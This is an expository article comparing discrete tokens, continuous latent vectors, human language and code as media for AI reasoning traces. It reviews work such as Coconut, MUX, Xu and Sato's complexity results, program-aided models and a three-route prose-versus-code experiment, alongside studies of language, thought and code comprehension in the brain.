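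Liu and colleagues took three existing kinds of network and changed only the messages. In a graph neural network, which models how objects affect one another, they rounded the sum of the messages arriving at each node. In a transformer, they rounded the output of attention in the last two layers. In a recurrent network whose modules take turns being active, they rounded what each module receives from the others. They report substantially better results in all three when the test combined familiar elements in new ways. The networks took no additional steps, so extra computation can't explain the improvement. This comparison is some of the cleanest evidence on what discreteness contributes by itself.

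Liu and colleagues suggest that shared symbols should make it easier to swap one module for another, but they trained their modules and codebook together, so their results don't quite show that separately trained modules could communicate through a common code. Ordinary text is a better example. Two language models from different companies can read each other's chains of thought, but a network with hidden states of another size can't use a 768-entry vector from GPT-2 unless someone trains a translator between them.

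### What a token leaves out

A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 16.6 bits, about as much as one 16-bit number in a hidden state. A hidden state with 4,000 such numbers could hold 64,000 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much as the token. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, an essay from the research group Aether, lists this difference first among the reasons to expect a move to continuous reasoning.

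That ratio overstates the loss. A network that tolerates noise can't be relying on the exact value of every bit. The next pass also receives more than the token, because the cache gives it access to the hidden states of earlier positions. But a layer can use only what the layers below it produced. A result that first appears in layer 80 is available to later positions from layer 81 upwards, and it can get back to layer 1 only through the token. The bottleneck therefore matters for long chains of dependent operations, which are the main reason for having intermediate steps.

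The essay also includes the reply that tokens may divide hidden states into just the categories that matter, in which case the discarded detail was unnecessary. This seems right for the car problem, because once the model has written "d/60 + 0.5 + d/80 = 4", it needs nothing else from the hidden state to finish. It seems less right when the model is undecided, because the token records the choice and drops the alternatives.

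A vector can keep several alternatives, for example as a weighted sum of their embeddings. Suleymanzade, Gozeten and colleagues (2026), in *MUX*, use a task where this helps. Given some whole numbers, put a plus or minus sign before each so that the total is as small as possible without being negative. For 3, 5 and 7, the possible sums after each number are:

- after 3: ±3
- after 5: ±2, ±8
- after 7: ±1, ±5, ±9, ±15

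The answer is 1. A network whose vector holds the whole set of sums finds it in three steps. A written trace that commits to one sign at a time can easily miss it, and a trace that lists every sum must write 14. But the set can double with every number, so a vector of fixed size eventually can't hold it.

### Depth against size

In *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, Xu and Sato (2026) work out how many steps such parallel processing can save. They represent a task as a graph in which each node is an operation and each arrow points from one operation to another that uses its result. The size of the graph is the number of nodes, and its depth is the length of the longest path. A chain of thought writes down one result at a time, so it can complete the task in a number of steps proportional to the size. Continuous reasoning can compute all the results at the same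 level in one round, so it can complete the task in a number of rounds proportional to the depth. In the card problem, merging 1,024 instructions in pairs takes 1,023 merges but only ten rounds.

A continuous network needs fewer rounds but must be wider. In Xu and Sato's construction, its number of parameters grows with the size of the graph, while the network that writes its steps needs only enough parameters for one operation at a time. Each continuous round also takes more computation. One type of continuous system in their analysis recomputes the entire sequence every round, whereas generating a token adds only one position. Xu and Sato argue that the waiting time is still similar, because hardware that generates tokens spends much of its time fetching stored states from memory.

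They also prove that no better method would let written traces catch up in the same number of steps. The class TCᵏ contains the problems solvable by circuits like those of TC⁰, but whose depth may grow as (log n)ᵏ. Continuous reasoning with about (log n)ᵏ rounds solves exactly the problems in TCᵏ, while a chain of thought with the same number of steps stays within TCᵏ⁻¹. As with very short traces, a constant-depth circuit can try every possible stretch of log n tokens at once, so the whole stretch is worth only one round. This gap depends on the unproved assumption that these classes differ, and the theorems allow a different network for every input length. The gap is one of speed, since a written trace with polynomially many steps can solve everything in P, as Merrill and Sabharwal showed.

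Xu and Sato also have a result that favours discrete steps. Counting the solutions to a set of constraints, such as the ways to colour a map, is often intractable, but random sampling can give a good estimate. A system that draws its tokens at random can run such a sampling procedure, and in some cases a deterministic continuous system can't match it. This advantage comes more from randomness than from symbols, so a continuous system with a source of random numbers might share it.

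### Coconut

Developers have no correct hidden states for a network to imitate, so they need another way to train it to reason in vectors. Coconut, a 2024 method that feeds the last hidden state back as the next input, starts from written solutions and removes their steps in stages. The model first learns to write ordinary chains of thought. Then one or more vectors replace the first written step in the training examples, and the model learns to write the remaining steps and the answer. The next stage replaces the second step too, and so on. For the car problem, a vector would first replace the sentence about d/60 and d/80, and the model would have to write the equation without that sentence. Hao and colleagues stress that this objective only trains the vector to help predict what comes next and does not require it to summarise the sentence it replaced.

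Hao and colleagues tried the method on GSM8K and on two sets of logic puzzles about invented categories, ProntoQA and ProsQA. Zou and colleagues quote the resulting accuracies:

| Method | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 16.5% | 93.8% | 76.7% |
| Chain of thought | 42.9% | 98.8% | 77.5% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 99.8% | 97.0% |
| Coconut without the stages | 14.4% | 52.4% | 76.1% |

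Coconut also generated an average of about 8 tokens and vectors on GSM8K, compared with 25 tokens for chain of thought. Without staged training, it did worse than answering directly on all three tests.

A puzzle from ProsQA shows where the vectors may have helped. Its roughly forty statements include that Fae is a tumpus and that Fae is a boompus, and the question is whether Fae is a gwompus or a bompus. The answer is gwompus, because every tumpus is a worpus, every worpus is a shumpus and every shumpus is a gwompus. The paths from boompus all end without reaching either candidate. A model that writes its steps has to pick one path in its first sentence, while a vector could represent both.

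However, the written-reasoning baseline was weak. It hardly beat direct answers on ProsQA, and its traces averaged 49 tokens, which is only enough to try one path. Current reasoning models write far longer traces and often go back to try another route. The base model was GPT-2, from 2019, and scores around 40% on grade-school problems are low by current standards. The table is useful mainly because it shows the pattern that later researchers tried to explain or remove.

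Zou and colleagues propose a fundamental trade-off in which committing more firmly at each step makes a system compute more accurately but explore less well. As evidence, they projected Coconut's vectors onto the vocabulary and found that no token had a probability above about 0.5 on a GSM8K problem or 0.6 on a ProsQA puzzle. But these results come from only one problem in each dataset, and a low probability may also mean that the vector encodes something other than a choice between tokens.

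### What changed in 2026

MUX, a continuous method, comes close to doing well at both arithmetic and search, which suggests that the trade-off may not be fundamental. It gives each vector its own training target. It divides a written solution into short pieces, such as "3+3=6", and builds a target for each piece from the tokens it contains. Each position's weight is 0.9 times the previous one, and the weights add up to 1. For these five tokens they are about 0.24, 0.22, 0.20, 0.18 and 0.16. The token "3" occurs in the first and third positions, so it gets 0.44 in total. No other combination of positions adds up to the same amount, so the order of the tokens can be recovered exactly. With equal weights, "3" would get 0.4 whichever two positions it occupied. The model learns to produce vectors that match these targets when projected onto the vocabulary, but in use it passes on the vectors themselves.

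Suleymanzade and colleagues compared MUX with other continuous methods on four sets of arithmetic problems, using base models of up to 8 billion parameters. MUX beat the other continuous methods in all 32 comparisons, and in 15 of them it also beat a model trained to write out its steps. The table shows results after training on a version of GSM8K with short symbolic solutions. SVAMP is a separate set of word problems.

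| Base model | GSM8K, written steps | GSM8K, MUX | SVAMP, written steps | SVAMP, MUX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 44.1% | 48.1% | 41.8% | 45.0% |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 61.6% | 56.7% | 66.7% | 63.6% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 71.5% | 65.0% | 71.0% | 77.1% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 71.7% | 68.1% | 73.1% | 80.1% |

MUX, a continuous method, now does better than written steps with GPT-2 on the same test where Coconut scored poorly with that model. MUX doesn't use rounding either, so most of Coconut's deficit must have come from how it was trained. In the larger models, written steps kept a lead of 4 to 7 points on GSM8K itself. MUX used only six vectors in these runs, too few to clearly show the slow growth of error in Theorem 4.8, and the results for the two largest models are single runs.

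MUX also did well at search. On the task with plus and minus signs, it reached 99.6%, against 92.8% for Coconut and 84.6% for written steps. On a version of the Game of 24, where the question is whether five cards can be combined to make 24, MUX reached 88.7%, against 78.6% for Coconut and 84.3% for written steps. Coconut's advantage over written steps in search therefore did not hold on every task.

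These gains depended on training targets taken from discrete, written steps. When Suleymanzade and colleagues varied how many of the six vectors had such a target, accuracy rose from 32.7% with none to 48.2% with all six. Every version used six vectors, so extra computation does not explain the increase. Suleymanzade and colleagues also cite an analysis by Cui and colleagues (2026), which found that methods trained only on the final result often learn shortcuts instead of step-by-step reasoning. Separate tests are needed to show whether anyone can read what such vectors contain.

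Zhou and Li got a much worse result with continuous steps. Before building their proof system, they compared ways of carrying an intermediate state through a 135-million-parameter model. The model had to apply an operation, such as a rearrangement, to the state repeatedly and then output the final state. When it fed its hidden states back as vectors, it was right 1% to 6% of the time beyond two steps. Rounding the stored values to a codebook raised that to between 10% and 15%. The version that worked also used tokens for the keys, by which later steps find a stored value, and its training moved gradually from short tasks to long ones. It was right every time at every length from 1 to 16. Gradual training achieved roughly nothing without token keys. The model could learn with token keys alone, but it needed three to four times as much training before it started to improve.

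Zhou and Li conclude that a state must be tied to discrete symbols to survive many steps inside a model. Their experiment is too narrow to support this, since it used one small model, one type of task and two random seeds. Failure after just two steps also looks more like a failure to learn than a slow build-up of noise. MUX shows that vectors can carry intermediate results when each vector has a training target, which the continuous versions in Zhou and Li's study do not seem to have had. In both studies, symbols made the steps easier to learn, as the steps themselves in Zhou and Li's study and as training targets in MUX.

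### The cost of training on vectors

Written steps also have their largest practical advantage in training. When a transformer learns from existing text, every token is known beforehand, so the hardware can process all positions of a passage in parallel. With continuous steps, each position needs the finished hidden state of the one before it, so the positions must be processed in order. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* describes two ways to reduce this slowdown. A developer can backpropagate through only the last few steps, or can train an ordinary language model first and convert it afterwards, as Hao and colleagues did. Neither had worked at large scale when the essay appeared.

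Continuous steps also lack training data, since the internet contains a great deal of reasoning written in words but nothing comparable in vectors. A model trained on this text is already good at reasoning in words, and retraining it to use vectors may take more computation than the shorter traces save. The disadvantage is smaller in reinforcement learning, where the model has to generate its attempts one token at a time anyway. As companies devote a larger share of their computing power to reinforcement learning, the relative computational disadvantage of continuous steps shrinks.

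### Vectors arranged like sentences

A builder can also make one part of a step discrete and leave another continuous. Drexler (2021), in *Language for Intelligent Machines*, proposes a medium for machines that keeps the structure of language but replaces its words. His longer report, *QNRs* (short for quasilinguistic neural representations), replaces words with embeddings and syntax with graphs. For the car problem, such a graph might have nodes for the distance, the two speeds and the rest at B, with links showing which quantities are divided and which are added. The links would be discrete, while each node's content would be a learned vector, which could record, for instance, that the speeds are averages without a phrase to express it.

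Drexler argues in *QNRs* that natural language has impoverished syntax and a vocabulary that gradient descent cannot adjust smoothly. He also wants machines to write things worth keeping, so that many systems could add to a shared store that works partly like a literature and partly like a memory searched by similarity. Coconut's vectors could not serve that purpose, because they exist only while one model works on one problem. A lasting store would need to keep old entries usable after the networks that wrote them had changed, a problem that text largely avoids because its vocabulary is fixed. Rounding would protect only the links in Drexler's proposed graph, and errors in the vectors could still build up as one system revised the work of another. The proposal is a research programme, so it has no accuracy figures to compare with those for Coconut or MUX.

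In Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's networks, the states are discrete, and real numbers such as road lengths are stored separately. The network can compare, move, add or increment these numbers, and its discrete state determines which operation it performs. Because the numbers are added with ordinary arithmetic, the network doesn't have to learn addition, and it computes the exact length of a path of a thousand roads.

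## What human language and programming languages each offer

Discrete reasoning steps have to be written in some language. Human languages such as English and programming languages such as Python are two existing options, and both come with large amounts of text for a system to learn from. They differ in several ways that matter even before anyone measures which leads to more correct answers.

| Property | Human language | Programming language |
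|---|---|---|
| Range of what can be said | Anything people talk about, including motives and doubts | Procedures and data that someone has defined exactly |
| Ambiguity | Common in words and in sentence structure | The grammar normally allows one reading |
| Meaning | Depends on context and shared knowledge | The language's rules settle it |
| Ways to say the same thing | Very many, often with slight differences in meaning | Also many, but programmers reuse a few of them |
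| Vagueness and partial knowledge | "Roughly" and "probably" need no numbers | The programmer has to choose a range or a probability |
| Running and checking | Needs a reader who understands it | An interpreter can run it |
| Training data | Plentiful on almost every subject | Plentiful for popular languages, scarcer for others |
| Readers | Anyone who knows the language | People who have learned to program |

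The sentence "They saw the building with a telescope", an example from *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora* (Casalnuovo, Sagae and Devanbu, 2018), illustrates the second row. It can mean that they looked through the telescope or that the building had one. Designers of programming languages exclude such structures so that a compiler can parse every program in only one way, but they don't always manage to fix the meaning too. For example, C has constructs with undefined behaviour, which different compilers may handle differently.

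Ambiguity has advantages too. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) argues that it lets speakers leave out what listeners already know and reuse short, easy words. The paper mentions an artificial language whose makers tried to remove all ambiguity, but it proved too complicated for people to learn and has since been revised several times. An ambiguous sentence in a trace probably does less harm when the network that wrote it reads it than when a person or a different model does, since they may take it to mean something else.

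### What each makes explicit

In the prose trace for the car problem, d is a distance in kilometres, the two drives take d/60 and d/80 hours, and the rest takes half an hour, so a reader can trace every number back to the question. The Python program shows the exact operations and their order, but it contains nothing about kilometres or hours. The variable name "driving" only helps human readers, since the program would print the same number if the variable were called "x". The equation for the solver specifies how the quantities relate, but not the steps for solving it.

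An interpreter catches a misspelled name or a division by zero, but not a program that leaves out the rest at B, which runs normally and prints about 137.1. To notice that the program doesn't match the story, a reader has to understand both.

Running code helps compare two traces that look different. Replacing the second line of the program with `d = driving / (1/60 + 1/80)` gives the same distance, apart from rounding, as anyone can confirm by running both versions. The test covers only the inputs someone tries, and no general procedure can decide, for every pair of programs, whether the two always agree. Two English paraphrases can't be compared even with this limited test.

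Suppose the question had given the outward speed as "about 60 km/h". A prose trace can keep the word "about" and conclude that the distance is about 120 km. A program needs someone to decide what range "about" covers. If it means 55 to 65 km/h, the distance is between 114 and 126 km. That is more informative than "about 120", but the precision comes from a range that the question didn't give.

### A judgement that code handles badly

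An employee misses a deadline and writes to her team, "I'm sorry if this caused anyone problems. It has been a busy month." The next day she stays late, unprompted, to help them catch up. If a system were asked whether the apology was sincere, its prose trace might read as follows.

> She uses the word "if" instead of admitting that the delay caused problems, and her second sentence is an excuse. But staying late was a sacrifice, and nobody had asked her to. She probably meant it and put it badly.

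A program for the same question could look like this:

```python
score = 0
if "sorry if" in message: score -= 2
if gives_excuse(message): score -= 1
if stayed_to_help: score += 4
print(score > 0)
```

If `gives_excuse` recognises the excuse, the program prints True. The interpreter runs every line exactly, but nothing justifies the numbers 2, 1 and 4, and `gives_excuse` hides a similar judgement. The programmer could have that function ask a language model. The model would then do the difficult part, and the code would only add up the results.

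The prose trace gives reasons that a reader can dispute, for example by pointing out that her manager was also in the office that evening. But it isn't necessarily more accurate, it has no stated rule for weighing the evidence, and no machine can run it to check whether the conclusion follows.

The problem extends beyond feelings. *Learning with Latent Language* (Andreas, Klein and Levine, 2017) points out that nobody can write a program by hand that recognises a small dog, but a network can learn what "small dog" means from captioned images.

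### Searching for a concept in words

Andreas and colleagues wanted to know whether concepts that are easy to express in human language would help a network learn new tasks from a few examples. Their method has three phases.

In the first, the system trains on many tasks, each with examples and a written description. An interpreter network f learns to turn an input x and a description w into the right output. A second network, the proposal model, learns to write a description from a task's examples.

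In the second phase, the system meets a new task with a handful of examples and no description. The proposal model writes a number of candidates, and the interpreter tries each one on the examples. The system keeps the candidate with the smallest total error:

w* = argmin_w Σ_j L(f(x_j, w), y_j)

Here x_j and y_j are the input and correct output of example j, and L measures how wrong the interpreter's output is. In the third phase, the interpreter applies w* to new inputs. That one string of words holds everything the system learned from the new examples.

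The first test used images of coloured shapes. The system was given four images that all illustrated a concept, such as "a blue shape near a yellow triangle", and had to judge whether a fifth image fitted. It was right 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 78% if it had been given the true description. Two other networks each reached 64%. One went straight from examples to answer, and the other did the same but was also trained to predict descriptions, which it did not use afterwards. Exposure to language during training therefore doesn't explain the system's gain on this test, although the second network came closer in the validation results for unfamiliar concepts, scoring 69% to the system's 72%.

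In the second test, the system saw five words that a hidden rule had altered and had to alter a sixth in the same way. It got 76% exactly right, and the best rival got 62%. The rules came from regular expressions, a formal notation for patterns in text, and people recruited online had described them in English. Andreas and colleagues could therefore compare the two languages directly, on a validation set of 500 problems:

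| Language of the descriptions | First candidate only | Best of 100 candidates | Description supplied with the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | – | – |
| English | 66% | 80% | 75% |
| Regular expressions | 60% | 76% | 88% |

English helped only when the system could search through many candidate descriptions. The best descriptions it generated then worked better than the ones people had written, partly because some people had written things like "I have no idea". In the search, English beat regular expressions by four points, which could be due to chance. When the system wrote regular expressions and a real regular-expression engine ran them, accuracy rose to 90%, and Andreas and colleagues see no reason to do without such an engine where one exists. The English version achieved most of that accuracy with an interpreter learned entirely from examples.

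The third test was a treasure hunt on a map. In each task the treasure lay at a fixed position relative to some landmark, but the agent knew neither the position nor the landmark. Without any examples, the proposal model wrote 100 plausible instructions, and the agent tried each about ten times. Using the instruction that earned the highest reward, the agent did better than a network that learned a vector for each task, and it improved further with practice. A random instruction in words usually leads to purposeful behaviour, such as walking to a spot near a landmark, while random changes to a network's parameters mostly produce aimless movement.

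These results support the idea that human language contains useful structure, with some qualifications. The captions in the image test came from a grammar with a 30-word vocabulary, far from full English. The descriptions the system found in that test rarely matched the true ones, even when its answers were right. Andreas and colleagues also didn't try a meaningless code of similar length, so part of the benefit could come from forcing the information through any short string of symbols. The regular expressions are the closest thing to such a control, and they did almost as well as English in the search.

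### How predictable code and prose are

Programmers write more repetitively than other people. Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2012), in *On the Naturalness of Software*, started from the observation that everyday language is simple and repetitive enough for statistical models to predict. They found that models designed for human language worked even better on code. The usual measure is the average entropy per token,

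H = −(1/n) Σ_i log₂ p(t_i | context)

where p is the probability that a model gave to the token that actually came next. A token with probability 1/2 contributes one bit and a token with probability 1/16 contributes four. Casalnuovo and colleagues put code at 8 to 16 times as predictable as English, which corresponds to a difference of three to four bits.

*Do People Prefer "Natural" code?* (2019) compared samples of Java and English with about 17 million tokens each. Java was about 3.0 bits per token more predictable than English for a model that sees only the two preceding tokens, and about 4.3 bits more predictable for a small neural network. Java also had the larger vocabulary, which the paper attributes to programmers continually inventing names.

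Casalnuovo and colleagues tested in two ways whether the whole difference could be due to code's stricter grammar, which leaves fewer choices. First they removed keywords, operators and punctuation from the code, and words like "the" and "and" from the English. The gap grew to about 6.6 bits for the neural network, so the content of code is repetitive too. Then they gave the models the grammatical structure of each sentence or program along with its words. With a larger network, the gap shrank from about 3.4 bits to 0.9. On this second measure, grammar explains most of the difference, but the remaining 0.9 bits still makes Java nearly twice as predictable as English. They suggest that programmers stick to familiar forms because code is hard to read and mistakes can have serious consequences.

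If they are right, people should also write more predictable English when misunderstanding is costly. For the small neural network, American federal law and cooking recipes were only about 1.1 bits less predictable than Java, while novels and plays were much less predictable. The law and recipe collections each cover a narrow subject, which also makes text repetitive, so the comparison doesn't prove that caution is the cause. It does show that human language can be nearly as regular as code without any change to its grammar. A builder might get some of this regularity by training a model to write plain, formulaic prose.

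Rounding to a token works best when the token is predictable, but a predictable token carries little information. When given the structure, the larger network predicted about 23% of Java tokens with complete certainty, mostly brackets and dots, compared with about 5% of English tokens. In the car program, a closing bracket is nearly certain, but the model could go wrong in deciding to subtract 30/60, and that decision barely affects an average over all tokens.

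Improbable code can still be a sign of a bug. *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* (2015) examined 8,296 bug fixes from ten software projects and found that language models gave faulty code a lower probability than other code, and that the probability rose once programmers had fixed it. Low probability could therefore help flag suspicious steps in a trace, but it might not reveal that a program omits the rest at B, because every line in that program is ordinary.

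### Whether people think in a language

People are the best-known example of a system that reasons well and writes its reasoning down, which raises the question of what language, if any, they reason in. The philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed that people think in a language of thought, an inner system of symbols that combine into sentence-like structures and that is distinct from English or any other spoken language.

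One of his arguments concerns systematicity. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. This would be a strange coincidence if thoughts were indivisible, but it follows naturally if they have parts that can change places. Similarly, a person who can work out the car trip with 60 km/h out and 80 km/h back can work it out with the speeds reversed. *Explainability Through Systematicity* disputes the inference from this pattern to inner symbols. "Systematicity of thought" may refer to how people think or to what they think about, and the structure may belong to the contents of thoughts rather than the process of thinking.

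Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum defended Fodor's language of thought hypothesis in 2022. According to Phillips (2024), in *A category theory perspective on the Language of Thought*, its recent proponents point to language-like properties in areas of the mind unrelated to speech, and call the hypothesis the "best game in town" for explaining them. Phillips objects that the hypothesis assumes a connection between symbols and other formats, such as those of perception, without explaining it. *The Cross‐Linguistic Coordination of Overt Attention and Speech Production* lists as open questions whether the inner language's representations are symbolic and whether its rules are logical or probabilistic.

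If Fodor was right, human thought relies on combinable symbols. That wouldn't show that an artificial system must use such symbols, or that it should write them in words. Fodor's symbols are also internal, so they are closer to what might happen inside a network's layers than to a written trace.

Fedorenko and colleagues ask whether people need ordinary language to think. Part of their evidence comes from people with severe aphasia, who have lost much of their ability to use words and grammar after brain damage. Some of them can still solve mathematical problems, reason about causes, and work out what another person believes. In brain scans of healthy people, the areas that respond when someone understands or produces sentences are largely inactive during arithmetic, logic and the other kinds of thinking that researchers have tested. Conversely, some people with intact language have serious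 difficulty reasoning.

They take ambiguity as further evidence that language is for communication rather than thinking. Thoughts don't seem ambiguous to the person who has them, so words with several meanings would be of little use in a language for thinking, though they would be useful in one for communication. In *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, the linguist Watumull disagrees, arguing that language creates thoughts and that communication is primarily with oneself. His case draws on aesthetics and linguistic theory, so it doesn't resolve the problem that people with aphasia pose for any claim that thinking requires words.

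Fedorenko and colleagues allow for symbols outside language. A person can compress the sight of nine objects into the word "nine" or the numeral "9", and working with numerals doesn't engage the language areas. They leave open whether thought as a whole relies on symbols, on something more like the internal numbers of a neural network, or on both. Their evidence is therefore compatible with Fodor's hypothesis and gives no reason to prefer vectors to tokens in a machine.

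The evidence from people with aphasia makes it plausible that some system can reason well without words, but it is little help in judging whether a network trained on text can. A person with aphasia keeps brain systems that can hold and revise a result over many seconds, whereas a standard language model can return a result to its first layer only by writing a token. The account of language as a means of communication may fit a written trace rather well, since a token conveys a result without the work behind it, much as a speaker's conclusion does.

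### Reading code in a brain scanner

Code resembles human language in having symbols, grammar and nested structure, so the brain might process both with the same areas. Ivanova, Srikant and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions* with 24 people who knew Python and 19 who knew ScratchJr, a children's language whose programs consist of pictures. Each person read short problems in a brain scanner and predicted the result. Some problems were in code and others described the same operations in English, so that comparing the two would separate reading code from working out the answer.

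The language areas responded less to code than to the sentences describing the same problems. Their response to ScratchJr was no stronger than their response to strings of made-up words. They responded somewhat more to Python, but this response didn't depend on whether the variable names were English words or Japanese ones that most participants couldn't understand. Code mainly activated the multiple demand system, a set of areas on both sides of the brain used for many difficult tasks, including holding things in memory and solving unfamiliar problems. This system responded more to code than to the sentences.

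Most of these participants had used the language they were tested on for only a few years, so longer practice might have changed the result. *Computer code comprehension shares neural resources with formal logical inference*, another 2020 experiment, studied 15 people with at least five years' experience. It also found that the areas that responded to code were separate from the language areas. They overlapped with the areas for formal logic and, to a lesser degree, with those for mathematics.

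Neither result implies that a machine needs separate components for prose and code. A transformer processes both with the same layers, and its training determines whether it handles them differently. The findings are more relevant to people who check traces. Reading code uses the brain's general problem-solving areas more heavily than reading the same content in English, even for people who know the programming language. Yet Ivanova and colleagues found that participants generally spent more time on the sentences than on the code. Their programs were only a few lines long, however, and a reviewer may find that a long program with many functions takes more time to follow than prose.

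## Testing whether a model reasons better in prose, code or logic

Comparing a model's scores on the same problems in English and in Python usually tests more than the language, because the model works through the English steps itself while an interpreter runs the Python. If the model scores higher with Python, code may be the better language to reason in, or the interpreter may be better at arithmetic than the model.

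### Program-aided models

In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) introduced program-aided language models, which write a program as their trace and use Python to do the calculation. They tested the idea on Codex, an old model that He-Yueya and colleagues later used to write equations. The table gives Codex's accuracy on GSM8K and on GSM-Hard, a version that replaces one number in each problem with a random integer of up to seven digits.

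| Trace | Executor | GSM8K | GSM-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Codex | 19.7% | 5.0% |
| Prose | Codex | 65.6% | 23.1% |
| Python | Codex | 23.2% | – |
| Python | Interpreter | 72.0% | 61.2% |

Programs run by an interpreter scored about 6 points higher than prose reasoning on problems with ordinary numbers, and 38 points higher on problems with large ones. Gao and colleagues compared the prose Codex wrote for the same 25 problems with small numbers and with large ones. The reasoning was nearly identical for 16 of them, so large numbers mainly caused arithmetic mistakes.

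Codex did far worse when it had to run its own programs than when it reasoned in prose, but this doesn't show that code is a bad language for a model to reason in. A prose trace for the car problem records that 3.5 hours of driving remain, and the model can use that number in its next step. The Python version includes the subtraction but not its result. Because the prompts put the answer straight after the program, Codex apparently had to do all the calculations at once, and it did little better than with no trace.

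A program is a good trace partly because of the ordinary language in it. Python ignores the meaning of variable names, but the model uses it when writing the program. When Gao and colleagues replaced meaningful names with arbitrary letters, accuracy fell from 71.8% to 59.0%, below the 63.1% for prose in the same test. Adding comments that explained the letters raised it to 69.0%.

### The three-route experiment

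Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, separated the effect of the language from that of the executor. They had each model solve every problem by three routes. On the prose route, the model reasoned in English and was not allowed to write code. On the simulation route, it wrote a Python program, worked through it in English and gave an answer. On the execution route, Python ran the same program.

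The experiment used 1,113 problems from 40 tasks with exact answers, including arithmetic, sorting, shortest paths and scheduling. Six models attempted every problem three times with different random seeds, which makes 20,034 attempts on each route.

| Route | Language | Executor | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | English | Model | 17.21% |
| Simulation | Python, then English | Model | 17.37% |
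| Execution | Python | Interpreter | 48.84% |

Prose and simulation differed by 0.15 points (95% confidence interval −0.30 to +0.61), so on these tasks, writing a program first made almost no difference on average when the model had to work out the answer itself. Running the program added 31.47 points (interval 29.20 to 33.71).

Tong and colleagues also split the second difference into two parts. Let C be the event that the program gives the right answer when Python runs it. Then

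Acc(execution) − Acc(simulation) = P(C) e − P(not C) r

Here e is the probability that the model gets a wrong answer from a correct program, and r is the probability that it gets the right answer when the program is wrong or fails to run. The first product was 33.08% and the second 1.61%. Since P(C) was 48.84%, e was about 68% and r about 3%. When a model had written a correct program, it failed about two times in three to work out what that program would return.

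Tong and colleagues attribute the gain to reliable execution, but running Python also provides much more computation. A short program can search thousands of routes in a moment, while a model simulating the program would have to write out the search. The programs could also call libraries such as PuLP, which passes optimisation problems to a specialised solver. On the six tasks that are NP-hard, meaning that no fast general method is known for them, accuracy rose from 17% with simulation to 70% with execution. The rise was smaller, from 47% to 86%, on three simple arithmetic tasks, where simulation requires much less work.

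The close match between prose and simulation also supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests, because the model reached its answer by reasoning in English on both routes. The experiment tests whether a program is a useful plan for that reasoning. It does not test how well a model would do if it recorded every intermediate value in code.

Low accuracy makes the result harder to apply elsewhere. Ten of the 40 tasks, with 106 problems in total, score zero on all three routes. Some involve sorting, which takes one line of Python, so the cause is probably the expected answer format or the grading. Without the ten tasks, the three accuracies would be about 19%, 19% and 54%, and the pattern would be the same. But if most of the other problems were also too hard for the models to solve in English, a better plan had few chances to help.

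The six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, were small or fairly old. Tong and colleagues also tested two stronger models on 350 of the problems, but calculated each accuracy from a different number of answers. The table also gives the share of all 350 problems that each model got right.

| Model and measure | Prose | Simulation | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, as reported | 42.6% | 41.4% | 54.0% |
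| GPT-5.4, out of 350 | 42.6% | 41.4% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, as reported | 52.7% | 73.4% | 77.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, out of 350 | 49.7% | 33.1% | 30.6% |

For GPT-5.4, execution stays ahead whether missing results are left out or counted as wrong. For Opus 4.6, the order reverses between the two counts, because the reported figure includes only 138 results from the execution route. Counting the missing results as wrong understates how well code performs if they are missing for technical reasons, but leaving them out may remove the hardest problems. The Opus 4.6 figures therefore can't show which route is best.

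### Whether prose adds only irrelevant variation

Tong and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of why code should do at least as well as prose when the executor stays the same. A trace has a core B, which determines the answer, and surface features U, such as the choice of words. The correct answer is Y = θᵀB + ε, where ε is noise. The executor predicts aᵀB + vᵀU, so a non-zero v means that it pays attention to irrelevant features. Prose has the same core as code, but its surface features contain some extra variation η:

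U_prose = U_code + η

The average of η is zero whatever B and U_code are, and η reveals nothing about the noise ε. The expected squared error is then

R = R_core(a) + vᵀΣv

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the surface features and R_core(a) is the same for both languages. Prose has the larger Σ, so no executor of this kind can do better with prose than with code. Suppose there is a single surface feature, with a variance of 1 in code and 4 in prose. An executor with v = 0.2 has an extra error of 0.04 with code and 0.16 with prose. One that ignores surface features has v = 0 and does equally well with both.

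The proof depends almost entirely on the assumption about η. If one assumed instead that code is prose plus irrelevant variation, such as brackets and type declarations, the same proof would favour prose. The traces for the car problem also show why the two languages may not share a core. The prose states the intermediate results 3.5 and 7/240, whereas the program only implies them, and an executor as simple as this one couldn't calculate them. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may fail when prose carries useful information.

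They tested the idea by translating programs into prose and giving a model the question together with the translation. Across three models, accuracy with the translations did not differ significantly from accuracy with the models' original prose. The results for Claude Haiku 4.5 were less favourable. Its accuracy was 32.7% with the question alone and 55.7% with its original prose. With translated programs, its accuracy was 42.4% when the translator had no examples to follow and 50.0% when it had five. In the main experiment, where the translator had ten examples, accuracy was still 4.5 points lower with translated programs than with the original prose. Poor translation explains part of this gap, since more examples helped, but the original prose may also have contained results that the programs lacked.

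### Mixing prose with code

A single reasoning trace can mix prose and code. *Code-Enabled Language Models Can Outperform Reasoning Models on Diverse Tasks* (Zhang, Colas and colleagues, 2025) introduces CodeAdapt, a method in which the model writes some English and some Python, receives the Python output, and continues for up to ten turns. The model also gets two worked examples for each type of task. These come from its own attempts at five training problems, each tried several times. The method keeps the solutions that most help the model solve the other four problems.

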